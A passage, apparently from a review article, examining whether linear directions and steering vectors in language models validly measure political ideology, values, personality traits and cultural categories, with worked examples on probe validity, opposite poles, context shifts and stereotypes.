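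The researchers wrote 552 prompts, one for each person who served in the 2019 to 2021 Congress and one for the president. In each prompt, they asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the first words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They probed the outputs of attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another, rather than whole hidden states. Each model has 1,024 heads. For each head, they trained a linear probe on half the politicians to predict their voting scores and tested it on the other half.

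Predictions from the best single head in each model correlated at about 0.85 with the real voting scores. Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885. Luck in picking the best of 1,024 heads is unlikely to explain these results, because the correlation was only about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the voting scores at random. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as the linear ones.

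The probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets. Kim and colleagues prompted the models with the names of 400 American outlets and applied the same 32 heads without retraining. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels score articles from left to right. Memorising legislators' scores would not have been enough to produce this result.

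However, a probe that detected only party could do as well on the legislators. Suppose eight legislators rank from 1 (most liberal) to 8, with Democrats in the first four places and Republicans in the last four. If we score every Democrat 0 and every Republican 1, the rank correlation with the true order is 0.87, although the scores don't distinguish between members of the same party. For two large parties of equal size that don't overlap, the correlation is √3/2, also about 0.87. The averages of 32 heads are almost exactly at this level.

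Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within each party, so their results don't show whether the direction distinguishes moderate Democrats from left-wing ones. A high correlation across all legislators doesn't guarantee that scores separate members of the same party well. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a language model's scores for Swiss legislators correlated at 0.963 with scores based on their votes, yet the model distinguished less well among Social Democrats than among members of other parties. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), probes used politicians' tweets to separate Democrats from Republicans with an AUROC of 0.935, but this also tests only differences between parties.

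The prompts contain little more than the name of a politician or news outlet, so the probes' predictions depend on what the model associates with that name, which could be just a reputation. Kim and colleagues partly address this problem by applying the probes to essays, token by token. The probes marked a passage on the benefits of immigration as liberal and one on its problems as conservative. This suggests that the direction responds to positions as well as names, but the researchers offered these passages as illustrations and left a systematic test for later.

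The researchers also used the probes' weights to steer the models' writing on nine political issues. The models wrote 1,134 short essays, with steering applied at different strengths to between 16 and 96 attention heads. When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, steering strength correlated with the essay's slant at 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. GPT-4o rated the slant, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten politically mixed human raters. In one example, steering to the right turned a statement supporting same-sex marriage into one that cited the biblical definition of marriage, so the direction may include religion as well as politics.

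In Llama, steering worked only in the first 21 layers, where the correlation was 0.54. Steering heads in the later layers had no effect (correlation −0.02), even though some of those heads predict voting scores. So a head can contain information about a politician's ideology without influencing what the model writes.

The direction also seems partly specific to American politics. When Kim and colleagues applied the Llama probes to 411 parties outside the United States, the predictions correlated at 0.53 with left–right scores based on party manifestos. The correlation was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some other countries.

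Even within American politics, a direction that works for one task may not work for another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions that predict the same voting scores and measured the effect on several tasks. The directions generalised well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating voters' preferences. Zhang suggests that the model encodes ideology in several partly separate structures. If so, a direction that agrees with legislators' votes could still predict citizens' votes poorly.

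### Ratings of everyday words

Kozlowski and Boutyline used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. For each of 32 scales, they computed a direction from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible. For each word, they averaged a model's hidden states over four simple prompts, such as a request to define the word, and projected the average onto every direction.

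The projections correlated with the average human ratings on all 32 scales, with correlations ranging from a little over 0.3 to above 0.8. Results were similar for a small and a large Llama model and for two Qwen models. This is good convergent evidence because the researchers derived the directions from antonyms and did not fit them to the ratings.

The relations between directions also matched the survey. When people's ratings on two scales rose and fell together, the corresponding directions tended to have a high cosine. An earlier study of word embeddings, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found that in one Gemma model the cosines between 28 directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. A prompt template would not easily produce this pattern, since each direction had its own antonyms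 and the prompts were the same for every word.

Steering gave further support. Let f and g be two directions of length 1, and w the hidden state of a word. Kozlowski and Boutyline replaced w with

w′ = w + α‖w‖f

where α was 0.33. The word's projection onto g then changes by α‖w‖(f · g), and f · g is the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.5, the projection onto g moves by about a sixth of the length of w. This much is arithmetic, and the model's answers need not follow it. But they did. When the researchers pushed a word toward "beautiful", the model became more likely to call it "soft" as well, and across pairs of scales such spillover was roughly proportional to the cosine. The effects were about ten times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one, but so were the effects on the scale the researchers were steering.

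The overlap between directions also makes their correlations with people's ratings harder to interpret. Psychologists have found that such ratings mostly reduce to three dimensions, the largest of which is good versus bad. Suppose people's ratings on kind–cruel correlate at 0.8 with their ratings on good–bad. A "kindness" direction that perfectly measured goodness and nothing else would then correlate at 0.8 with the kindness ratings. To rule this out, each direction would have to correlate more strongly with ratings on its own scale than with ratings on the others, which is Campbell and Fiske's second rule.

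The directions can't all measure goodness, because they would then be nearly parallel. Their first three components explain just over 45% of their variance in the small Llama model and 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the 32 directions were unrelated. The remaining variance is large enough to reflect distinct attributes, but the shared part could still account for a fair amount of each correlation.

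However, removing the overlap lowers agreement with human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which makes the embeddings vary equally in every direction, agreement fell by about 20%. People's ratings mix attributes, so a direction that separates those attributes will match the ratings less well. A researcher who removes religion from "traditional" should expect lower agreement with raters who think of tradition as religious, even if the new direction measures deference to custom better.

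The 2025 study dropped the liberal–conservative scale, the one closest to the subject here, because the ratings varied too much for a reliable average. This is to be expected with a contested category. If half the raters place a word at 2 on a seven-point scale and half place it at 6, the average is 4, and a direction that reproduces that average matches no rater's score. Good results for soft–hard therefore may not carry over to "progressive".

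### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's circle predicts the relations among many values at once. A value's place depends on the goals behind it, so benevolence (caring for people close to oneself) is next to universalism (concern for everyone), while self-direction is opposite conformity. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Conservation is opposite openness to change and includes tradition, conformity and security. Much of what people call "traditional" belongs to this region.

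Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether directions for 20 values have this arrangement. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. For each value they computed a direction, then subtracted the average of all 20 directions, which removes anything the directions have in common. Finally, they compared the cosine between each pair of directions with the theory's prediction,

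T = cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between the two values around the circle. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and values on opposite sides −1.

The researchers compared two families of methods. The first starts from differences between hidden states. It includes CAA, the difference of means described earlier, and SAS, which computes the difference after splitting hidden states into many sparse features. The second adjusts a vector until it changes the model's output as desired, whether or not the vector resembles anything in the hidden states. The table gives the rank correlation with Schwartz's circle and how much more often the model chose the answer that expresses the value when steered.

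| Method | Circle, Qwen base | Circle, Qwen instruct | Circle, Llama base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (differences) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 points | 19.9 points |
| CAA (differences) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer (differences) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer (differences) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Hidden states, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
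| BiPO (outputs) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT (outputs) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (outputs) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In the Qwen base model, OPT steered about as well as SAS, but its vectors showed no significant relation to the circle. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents a value, because many different vectors can push a model toward the same answer. Steering and fit to the circle were harder to separate in Llama, where three of the four difference methods matched the circle and also steered far better than the output methods.

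The difference methods also had more orderly side effects. When Abootorabi and colleagues used them to steer toward one value, the gains on other values tended to shrink, and then turn into losses, the farther those values were from the target around the circle. With the output methods, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama.

Differences in writing style probably don't explain the circle. People wrote most of the answers that express a value, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. But after one model paraphrased every question and answer, the correlation stayed at 0.46 for CAA in Qwen and fell only from 0.51 to 0.44 for SAS.

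Overlapping labels are a more serious concern. Most of the texts come from a collection of arguments that annotators could label with several values each. If many arguments carry both "benevolence" and "universalism", the two directions share examples and will be similar in any model. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample that favoured arguments with a single label. In Qwen, SAS fell to 0.31 and CAA to 0.32, although the figure for unsteered hidden states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. Only about half the arguments in this sample had a single label, so some overlap remained. Some of the circular pattern may therefore come from the annotators, who presumably share the associations that the theory describes.

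The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, also overstate the certainty because their calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent. Each direction appears in 19 pairs, so one odd direction affects all 19. A fairer test would be to shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often the shuffled versions match the circle as well as the original does.

Other researchers have found partial versions of the same structure. Han and colleagues found a rough circle, in which two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten values. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports that directions for values in the same region of the circle resembled one another. Other similarities conflicted with the theory, and the paper concludes that language models "do not replicate the human value system".

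### Students' answers to questionnaires

Schwartz's circle is an idealised theory, and even human questionnaire data fit it only approximately. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compared directions with people's answers. 272 Taiwanese university students completed seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires yield 16 scores for traits such as extraversion, loneliness, and independent and interdependent views of the self.

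To compute a direction for a trait, the researchers gave a model a full set of questionnaire answers as a persona. The answers about the target trait were all at the maximum in one version and all at the minimum in the other, and the answers about the other 15 traits were random. This design is much better than contrasting texts that differ in many ways at once. If the directions for two traits are similar, the researchers can't have caused it by writing examples in which the traits occur together.

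They then compared the cosines between the 16 directions with the correlations between the students' scores, and tested the match by shuffling the trait names. The two sets of values correlated at 0.66 in the largest Qwen model with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions and hold conversations), and at 0.42 and 0.37 in two mid-sized ones. On average, similar wording in the questionnaires explained almost none of the match. The result for the largest model depended on the layer, falling to 0.51 at a layer chosen by a fixed rule.

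None of the seven models without instruction tuning exceeded 0.14. Abootorabi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the match to Schwartz's circle weakening after instruction tuning. The studies used different models and elicited the directions differently. Hsu and colleagues asked the model to adopt a persona, which instruction tuning probably makes easier, while Abootorabi and colleagues had it process written answers. There is not yet good evidence that instruction tuning generally strengthens or weakens human-like structure.

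Hsu and colleagues also found signs that models exaggerate the correlations between traits. In a separate test, they gave a model one student's real answers to one questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to the other six. They plotted the correlations between traits in the predictions against those among the students and measured the slope. A slope above 1 means that the correlations, whether positive or negative, are stronger in the predictions than among the students. The largest Qwen model with instruction tuning had a slope of 1.53.

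Noise in short questionnaires could explain part of this, because it makes the human correlations look too weak. After a correction for noise, models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for whole questionnaires. With all 16 separate scores, the corrected slopes fell below 1. Hsu and colleagues attribute the drop to a few two-item scores whose reliability is hard to estimate, and using only the most reliable scores brought the slopes back to between 1.22 and 1.36. The exaggeration is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

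A correlation can't reveal such exaggeration. Suppose three pairs of traits correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 among people, and at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 in a model. The two sets of numbers correlate perfectly, although every relation is 50% stronger in the model. Across the 14 models that Hsu and colleagues tested, those whose directions matched the students' scores more closely also tended to exaggerate the relations between traits more, roughly as a stereotype does. The correlation between the closeness of the match and the steepness of the slope was 0.68.

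### Distances between countries

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared three models directly with the World Values Survey. They gave the models thousands of everyday situations, such as receiving a gift, each set in a named country. They then averaged the hidden states for each country and measured the distances between these averages. For the 43 countries that the survey also covers, these distances correlated with distances in survey answers at 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen.

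This is limited evidence about cultural directions, because distances between countries don't test any particular line, such as traditional to progressive. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and a level of wealth as well as values, and a model could place them close together for any of these reasons. Arif and colleagues also built the situations from separate national profiles, so the situations differed from country to country, and some of the distance may reflect differences in topic.

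### Associations, behaviour and unexplained variance

When a direction agrees with raters, it matches what those raters associate with a word. If Americans tend to think of a group as traditional, and American text describes it that way, a direction will place the group near the traditional pole and match the survey, whether or not its members hold traditional views. Both the stereotype reading and the model-structure reading therefore predict high agreement with US raters. Slant ratings of news outlets share this problem to some extent, since they record how analysts judge an outlet. Votes and students' own answers are better evidence because they come from the people the scores describe.

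The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance unexplained and even 0.8 leaves 36%. Noise in the human data accounts for some of this. If the human data have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect direction could correlate with them at only √0.8 ≈ 0.89. But correcting a correlation of 0.5 for that noise raises it only to 0.56, which leaves almost 70% unexplained. Religion, wealth or general approval could each explain part of the remaining variance, and could also have produced part of the agreement between the directions and the human data.

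A more informative test for politicians would remove names and party labels from their speeches, then compare projection scores with voting records within each party. If a direction only detects party, its scores would have a correlation near zero with voting records in both parties. A direction that tracks political positions should rank moderates and hardliners correctly, including legislators whose reputation differs from their record.

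For cultural groups, researchers would need two surveys, one in which members report their own views and another in which outsiders guess them. Let A be the members' average answers, P the outsiders' guesses and D the direction's scores for the same groups. The partial correlation between D and A, holding P fixed, is

(r_DA − r_DP × r_PA) / √((1 − r_DP²)(1 − r_PA²))

Suppose the direction correlates at 0.5 with members' answers and at 0.8 with outsiders' guesses, and the guesses correlate at 0.6 with the answers. The partial correlation between the direction and the answers, controlling for the guesses, is then (0.5 − 0.48)/0.48 ≈ 0.04. The direction would look moderately accurate, but outsiders' beliefs would account for almost all of that accuracy. If the direction correlated at 0.7 with members' answers instead, the partial correlation would be 0.46, which would be hard to explain by stereotypes.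 Both surveys would have to be fairly reliable, because controlling for noisy guesses would only partly remove the effect of the stereotype.

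## Whether one straight line can represent the category

A direction can agree fairly well with people's own answers while doing little more than telling two kinds of text apart. Researchers who treat it as a scale from traditional to progressive are making four claims:

1. A flat boundary separates the hidden states of traditional texts from those of progressive texts.
2. The poles are opposites, so moving toward one means moving away from the other.
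3. Intermediate texts fall between the poles in the right order.
4. Equal distances along the line mean equal differences in how progressive the texts are.

Accuracy and AUROC bear mainly on the first claim, which implies none of the others.

### Testing the four claims

A linear probe tests separation directly, because it can sort the texts perfectly only if a flat boundary separates them. But the researcher may score texts along a different direction, such as the difference of means, which can separate them less well. Suppose two progressive texts are at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and two traditional texts are at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both progressive texts and −1 for both traditional ones, so a probe can separate them perfectly. The two groups' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means uses only the first number. Along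 that direction, one traditional text scores above one progressive text, and the AUROC is 0.75. Researchers who score with a difference of means should therefore report how well that direction separates new texts, as well as the probe's accuracy.

A direction can separate two poles perfectly even when they are not opposites. Suppose the first number measures progressive content and the second measures traditional content. A neutral text is at (0, 0), a progressive one at (4, 0) and a traditional one at (0, 4). The difference of means, (4, −4), separates the progressive text from the traditional one, but the step from neutral to progressive is perpendicular to the step from neutral to traditional, so the poles are two separate attributes.

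Researchers can check this by collecting neutral texts and computing two directions:

d_P = mean(progressive) − mean(neutral)

d_T = mean(traditional) − mean(neutral)

If the poles are opposites, the cosine between d_P and d_T should be near −1. In the example it is 0.

The neutral texts need care. If they are bland while the texts at both poles argue for something, both directions will include strength of opinion. Write c for the category and o for strength of opinion, and suppose the two are perpendicular. Then d_P = c + o and d_T = −c + o, and their cosine is

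(‖o‖² − ‖c‖²) / (‖o‖² + ‖c‖²)

If o is half as long as c, the cosine is only −0.6, even though the poles are exact opposites on the category. To test whether o is strength of opinion, a researcher could score fierce arguments about an unrelated subject, such as football tactics, along d_P + d_T. High scores would suggest that it is. Using different neutral texts for each direction also helps, because random error in a shared neutral average pushes the cosine upward.

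A single score from traditional to progressive may not distinguish a text that is both from one that is neither. A speech that urges same-sex couples to marry in church and teach their children strict obedience is both, while a weather forecast is neither. The two texts could get the same score near the midpoint, and a researcher who called them "moderate" would be wrong about each. Separate scores for traditional and progressive content would distinguish them. Studies of people give some reason to expect this problem, since they found that individualism and collectivism are separate traits.

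A direction can put moderate texts in the wrong order because the contrast pairs usually contain only clear examples of each pole, so nothing constrains where moderate texts land. Testing the order requires texts that people have ranked, such as five versions of the same editorial from strongly traditional to strongly progressive. The middle versions need a separate check, because a direction that orders the five as 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 still has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true order, even though it reverses the three moderate versions.

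Equal distance is the hardest claim to establish. Suppose experts consider the five versions equally spaced, but their scores are −3, −2.8, 0, 2.8 and 3. These scores put the versions in the right order, but averaging them can still rank newspapers wrongly. If one newspaper publishes editorials at positions 1 and 4, and another publishes one at position 2 and two at position 3, the experts' averages are 2.5 and 2.67, so the second newspaper is slightly more progressive. But their average scores are −0.1 and −0.93, which make the first look more progressive. Researchers can test for this problem by checking whether each step in the experts' ratings changes the score by about the same amount.

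### What the formal hypothesis guarantees

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) unifies the three linear claims described by Lee and colleagues. Its analysis starts from the model's last step, where one vector λ represents the text so far and a vector γ(y) represents each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)).

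A concept in their framework is binary, such as male to female, and pairs of words that differ only in that concept define it. The concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two word vectors points the same way for every pair:

γ("queen") − γ("king") = αγ̄, with α > 0

and similarly for "woman" and "man", possibly with a different α. The connection to probes follows in one step. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities gives

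log[P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = αλ · γ̄

so a single direction, γ̄, gives the log odds for every such pair, up to a scale factor. Park and colleagues also prove that adding a related vector to λ changes the odds for the target concept without changing the odds for concepts that can vary independently of it.

Researchers tested 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word. But the concepts were mostly grammatical forms, translations and simple word relations. None resembled "progressive", which has no agreed list of word pairs.

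Under the formal hypothesis, each equal step along the line multiplies the odds of one word over another, such as "queen" over "king", by the same factor. That doesn't make the difference between a moderate and a radical editorial equal to the difference between a moderate and a conservative one. The definition also includes no neutral point or intermediate values. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises the restriction to binary concepts with single-token pairs, and notes that it can be unclear which concept such pairs isolate.

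Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to λ leaves every probability unchanged but can change the cosines. This affects how to read the test for opposites at the last layer, because a cosine of exactly −1 stays the same under any such transformation, while a cosine of −0.4 could become almost any value between −1 and 1. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles differently, based on how word vectors vary across the vocabulary, so that independent concepts should be perpendicular.

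A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the framework to concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal. "Traditional" may be closer to this kind of concept than to male versus female, because a text that isn't traditional need not have an opposite quality. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the geometric patterns in both papers appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. A researcher who finds such a pattern among cultural concepts should therefore check whether arbitrary word lists also produce it.

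### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on one line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that the days of the week and the months each form a circle in two dimensions inside the model. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if places were spread so that knowing one didn't help predict the other. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values.

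To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the model's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have this structure without being able to use it for the task.

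A line through such a circle can look successful. Put the seven days at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1 and project them onto the line from Monday to Thursday:

| Mon | Sun | Tue | Sat | Wed | Fri | Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.78 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The line puts Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order, but it also puts Saturday exactly halfway between Monday and Thursday. A researcher who tested only Monday to Thursday would not notice that Saturday is misplaced.

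The model may represent days less continuously than the circle suggests. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the hidden state toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the state about as much as clock times did. Moving the state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train.

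Gupta and colleagues also moved the state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This experiment is a good template for testing cultural directions. If "traditional" and "progressive" were two separate states, the points between them might not correspond to any moderate position, and steering halfway could make the output switch abruptly.

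No one has similarly demonstrated a circle for any cultural category. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they are unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Under their definition, a category with two independent components would count as two one-dimensional features, so representing it would take two lines.

### Four political axes instead of one

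Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right direction confounds distinct concepts. They cite France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. They split the axis into four:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
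| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, using definitions based on the political quiz 8values. They computed directions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using differences of means, linear probes, and a method that takes the main direction of variation among the differences within each left-right pair.

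The last of these methods gave the clearest sign of confounding. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues describe this as the model disentangling the concepts in its later layers. But they also found that left and right statements overlapped almost completely in early layers, so the high similarity may mean that both directions reflected some general feature of the texts before the model had separated the political positions. In either case, how similar two political concepts appear depends heavily on the layer.

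Linear probes for the separate dimensions identified the leaning of held-out statements with 92 to 96% average accuracy, depending on the model and using the best layer for each. A single left–right probe also did well on these statements, but its accuracy fell on statements from other sources, while the separate probes stayed accurate. This is reasonable evidence that the single axis depended on how topics and positions were combined in its training examples.

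The comparison somewhat favors the four axes, because some of the new statements came from the 8values questionnaire, which also supplied the definitions. It also doesn't show that four is the right number. The "society" dimension alone covers technology, religion, education, culture and LGBTQ issues, and a person could easily be progressive about technology but traditional about marriage.

### When the pairs disagree about the direction

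*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) offers a simpler warning sign. Adding a steering vector often works on average but pushes some answers the wrong way, and Braun looked for geometric properties that predict how often this happens. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, Braun computed a steering vector as the difference of means from 250 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions.

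Two properties predicted more reliable steering. One was the agreement among pairs, measured by the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the resulting line, for which Braun used

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻)/2)

d′ is the gap between the two average scores divided by the typical spread within each group. In the earlier example where a probe succeeded but the difference of means gave an AUROC of 0.75, d′ is only 0.67. In Braun's interpretation, steering becomes unreliable when a single line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

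Both properties take little compute to measure for a cultural direction, and low values would be good reason to suspect that "progressive" covers several things. High values are less informative, because pairs that share a flaw also agree with one another. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the prompts gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well.

Braun also rescales the scores so that one pole's average is −1 and the other's is 1. Such a score can be read as a degree only if the line approximates the representation well, distance along the line encodes strength, and the line means the same thing in every context.

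### The same line in a different context

The assumption about context can fail within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions together with each possible answer. They trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and it worked well on new questions. But after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

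The original probe might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, where the expected answer is false, so that it could not rely on what the model was supposed to say. They replayed a conversation in which an AI model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's scores for questions about chakras reversed, while those for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. When the conversation was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, which the model had presented as fiction, caused much smaller changes.

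The effect of steering could also reverse. A direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty context made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. In the conversation about consciousness, however, steering pushed answers the same way throughout. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how common reversals are. They still treat the result as a problem of construct validity, because a direction that correlates with factuality in one context may represent something else in another.

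In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a political viewpoint rearranges the relations among concepts. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". Under each instruction they recomputed 33 directions, including liberal–conservative and good–bad, and projected 9,493 common words onto them.

With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction was unrelated to its position on the good–bad direction (r = 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). The directions themselves shifted in the same way, with a cosine between "liberal" and "good" of 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. A one-unit shift toward "good"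 would therefore raise a text's liberal score by 0.39 in the first case and lower it by 0.47 in the second.

These changes resemble differences in how people write. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and compared the relations among the same 33 concepts. The differences between the two sets of embeddings correlated at an average of 0.64 with the differences between personas in eight language models. The rearrangement also predicted how steering one concept affected judgments about others.

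Readings from fixed probes also changed. Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them to political claims that liberals tend to endorse. The median probability that these claims were true, according to one probe, was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative persona. Because the probe was the same each time, the hidden states for these claims must have changed.

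The overall arrangement of the space stayed very similar across personas, and the probes mostly remained accurate on uncontroversial statements. The largest changes appeared at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged over the user's prompt and any prefilled reply, the differences between personas were about half as large. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model preparing a partisan answer. But the changes were greatest for contested categories, so researchers who use a cultural direction should score the same texts after several different openings and under several personas.

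### When a summary is good enough

One can defend a single line without claiming that the model represents culture on one. A grade average combines performance in mathematics and history, and it can still be useful for predicting who will finish a degree. Similarly, a progressive score could summarise several attitudes whose structure is more complicated than a line. This seems right, but how much the summary can support depends on the use:

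| Use of the score | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Sorting clear cases into two groups | The direction separates the poles in similar texts |
| Ranking individual texts | It also orders the moderate texts correctly |
| Comparing the averages of two newspapers | Equal distances mean roughly equal differences |
| Treating a low progressive score as a high traditional one | The poles are opposites |
| Comparing scores across prompts or personas | The direction keeps its meaning in each context |

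A single line also summarises several attitudes better when they correlate. Suppose a researcher measures four attitudes on scales with equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation r ≥ 0. The best single line then captures (1 + 3r)/4 of the total variance, which is 70% when r = 0.6 but only 32.5% when r = 0.1. The correlations have to hold in the texts the researcher wants to score. A line that summarises American opinion columns well could do badly on texts from countries where cultural and economic views are nearly unrelated, much as Hu and colleagues' single-axis probe did worse on new kinds of statements.

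Even a line that captures most of the variance can mislead about particular cases. Suppose a party scores −2 on economics, where negative means left, and +2 on national identity. Its average is 0, the same as for a party with middling views on both. The average accurately reflects the balance between the two scores, but calling both parties "moderate" would be a mistake. Separate scores would show the difference.

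## Telling a stereotype from a group's actual views

A direction can order texts correctly and still misplace groups of people, because models learn about groups from text, and a group's members write only some of it. When ordinary members write about their lives, they usually don't name the group. Outsiders who describe the group name it, and so do its most visible members, such as politicians, clergy and activists, who often hold stronger views than the people they speak for.

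Suppose 70% of a religious minority think parents should have a say in whom their children marry. Ordinary members write 10% of the passages that name the minority, and 70% of their passages associate it with that view. Outsiders write 60% of the passages, and 90% of theirs make the association. The minority's leaders write the other 30%, and all of theirs make it. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would make the association in 7 + 54 + 30 = 91% of cases, which matches the text but is 21 percentage points higher than the share of the minority who hold the view.

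A direction computed from this model could reflect real structure in the model and, on Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, even be a valid measure of how text portrays the group, but it would still be a poor measure of what the group's members think.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) looked for stereotypes in the hidden states of three open models. In one example, a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the text says the grandson is struggling. The researchers added either the correct answer (the grandson) or the stereotyped one (the grandfather), and trained linear probes to tell the two versions apart. The probes worked best in the middle layers, with average F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

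But the stereotyped answer was always wrong, so the probes may have partly detected errors. The hidden states also had their largest estimated influence on the answer much later, at the final layer. As with tense in the earlier probing studies, reading a stereotype from a layer doesn't show that the model uses it there.

### Three measurable signs

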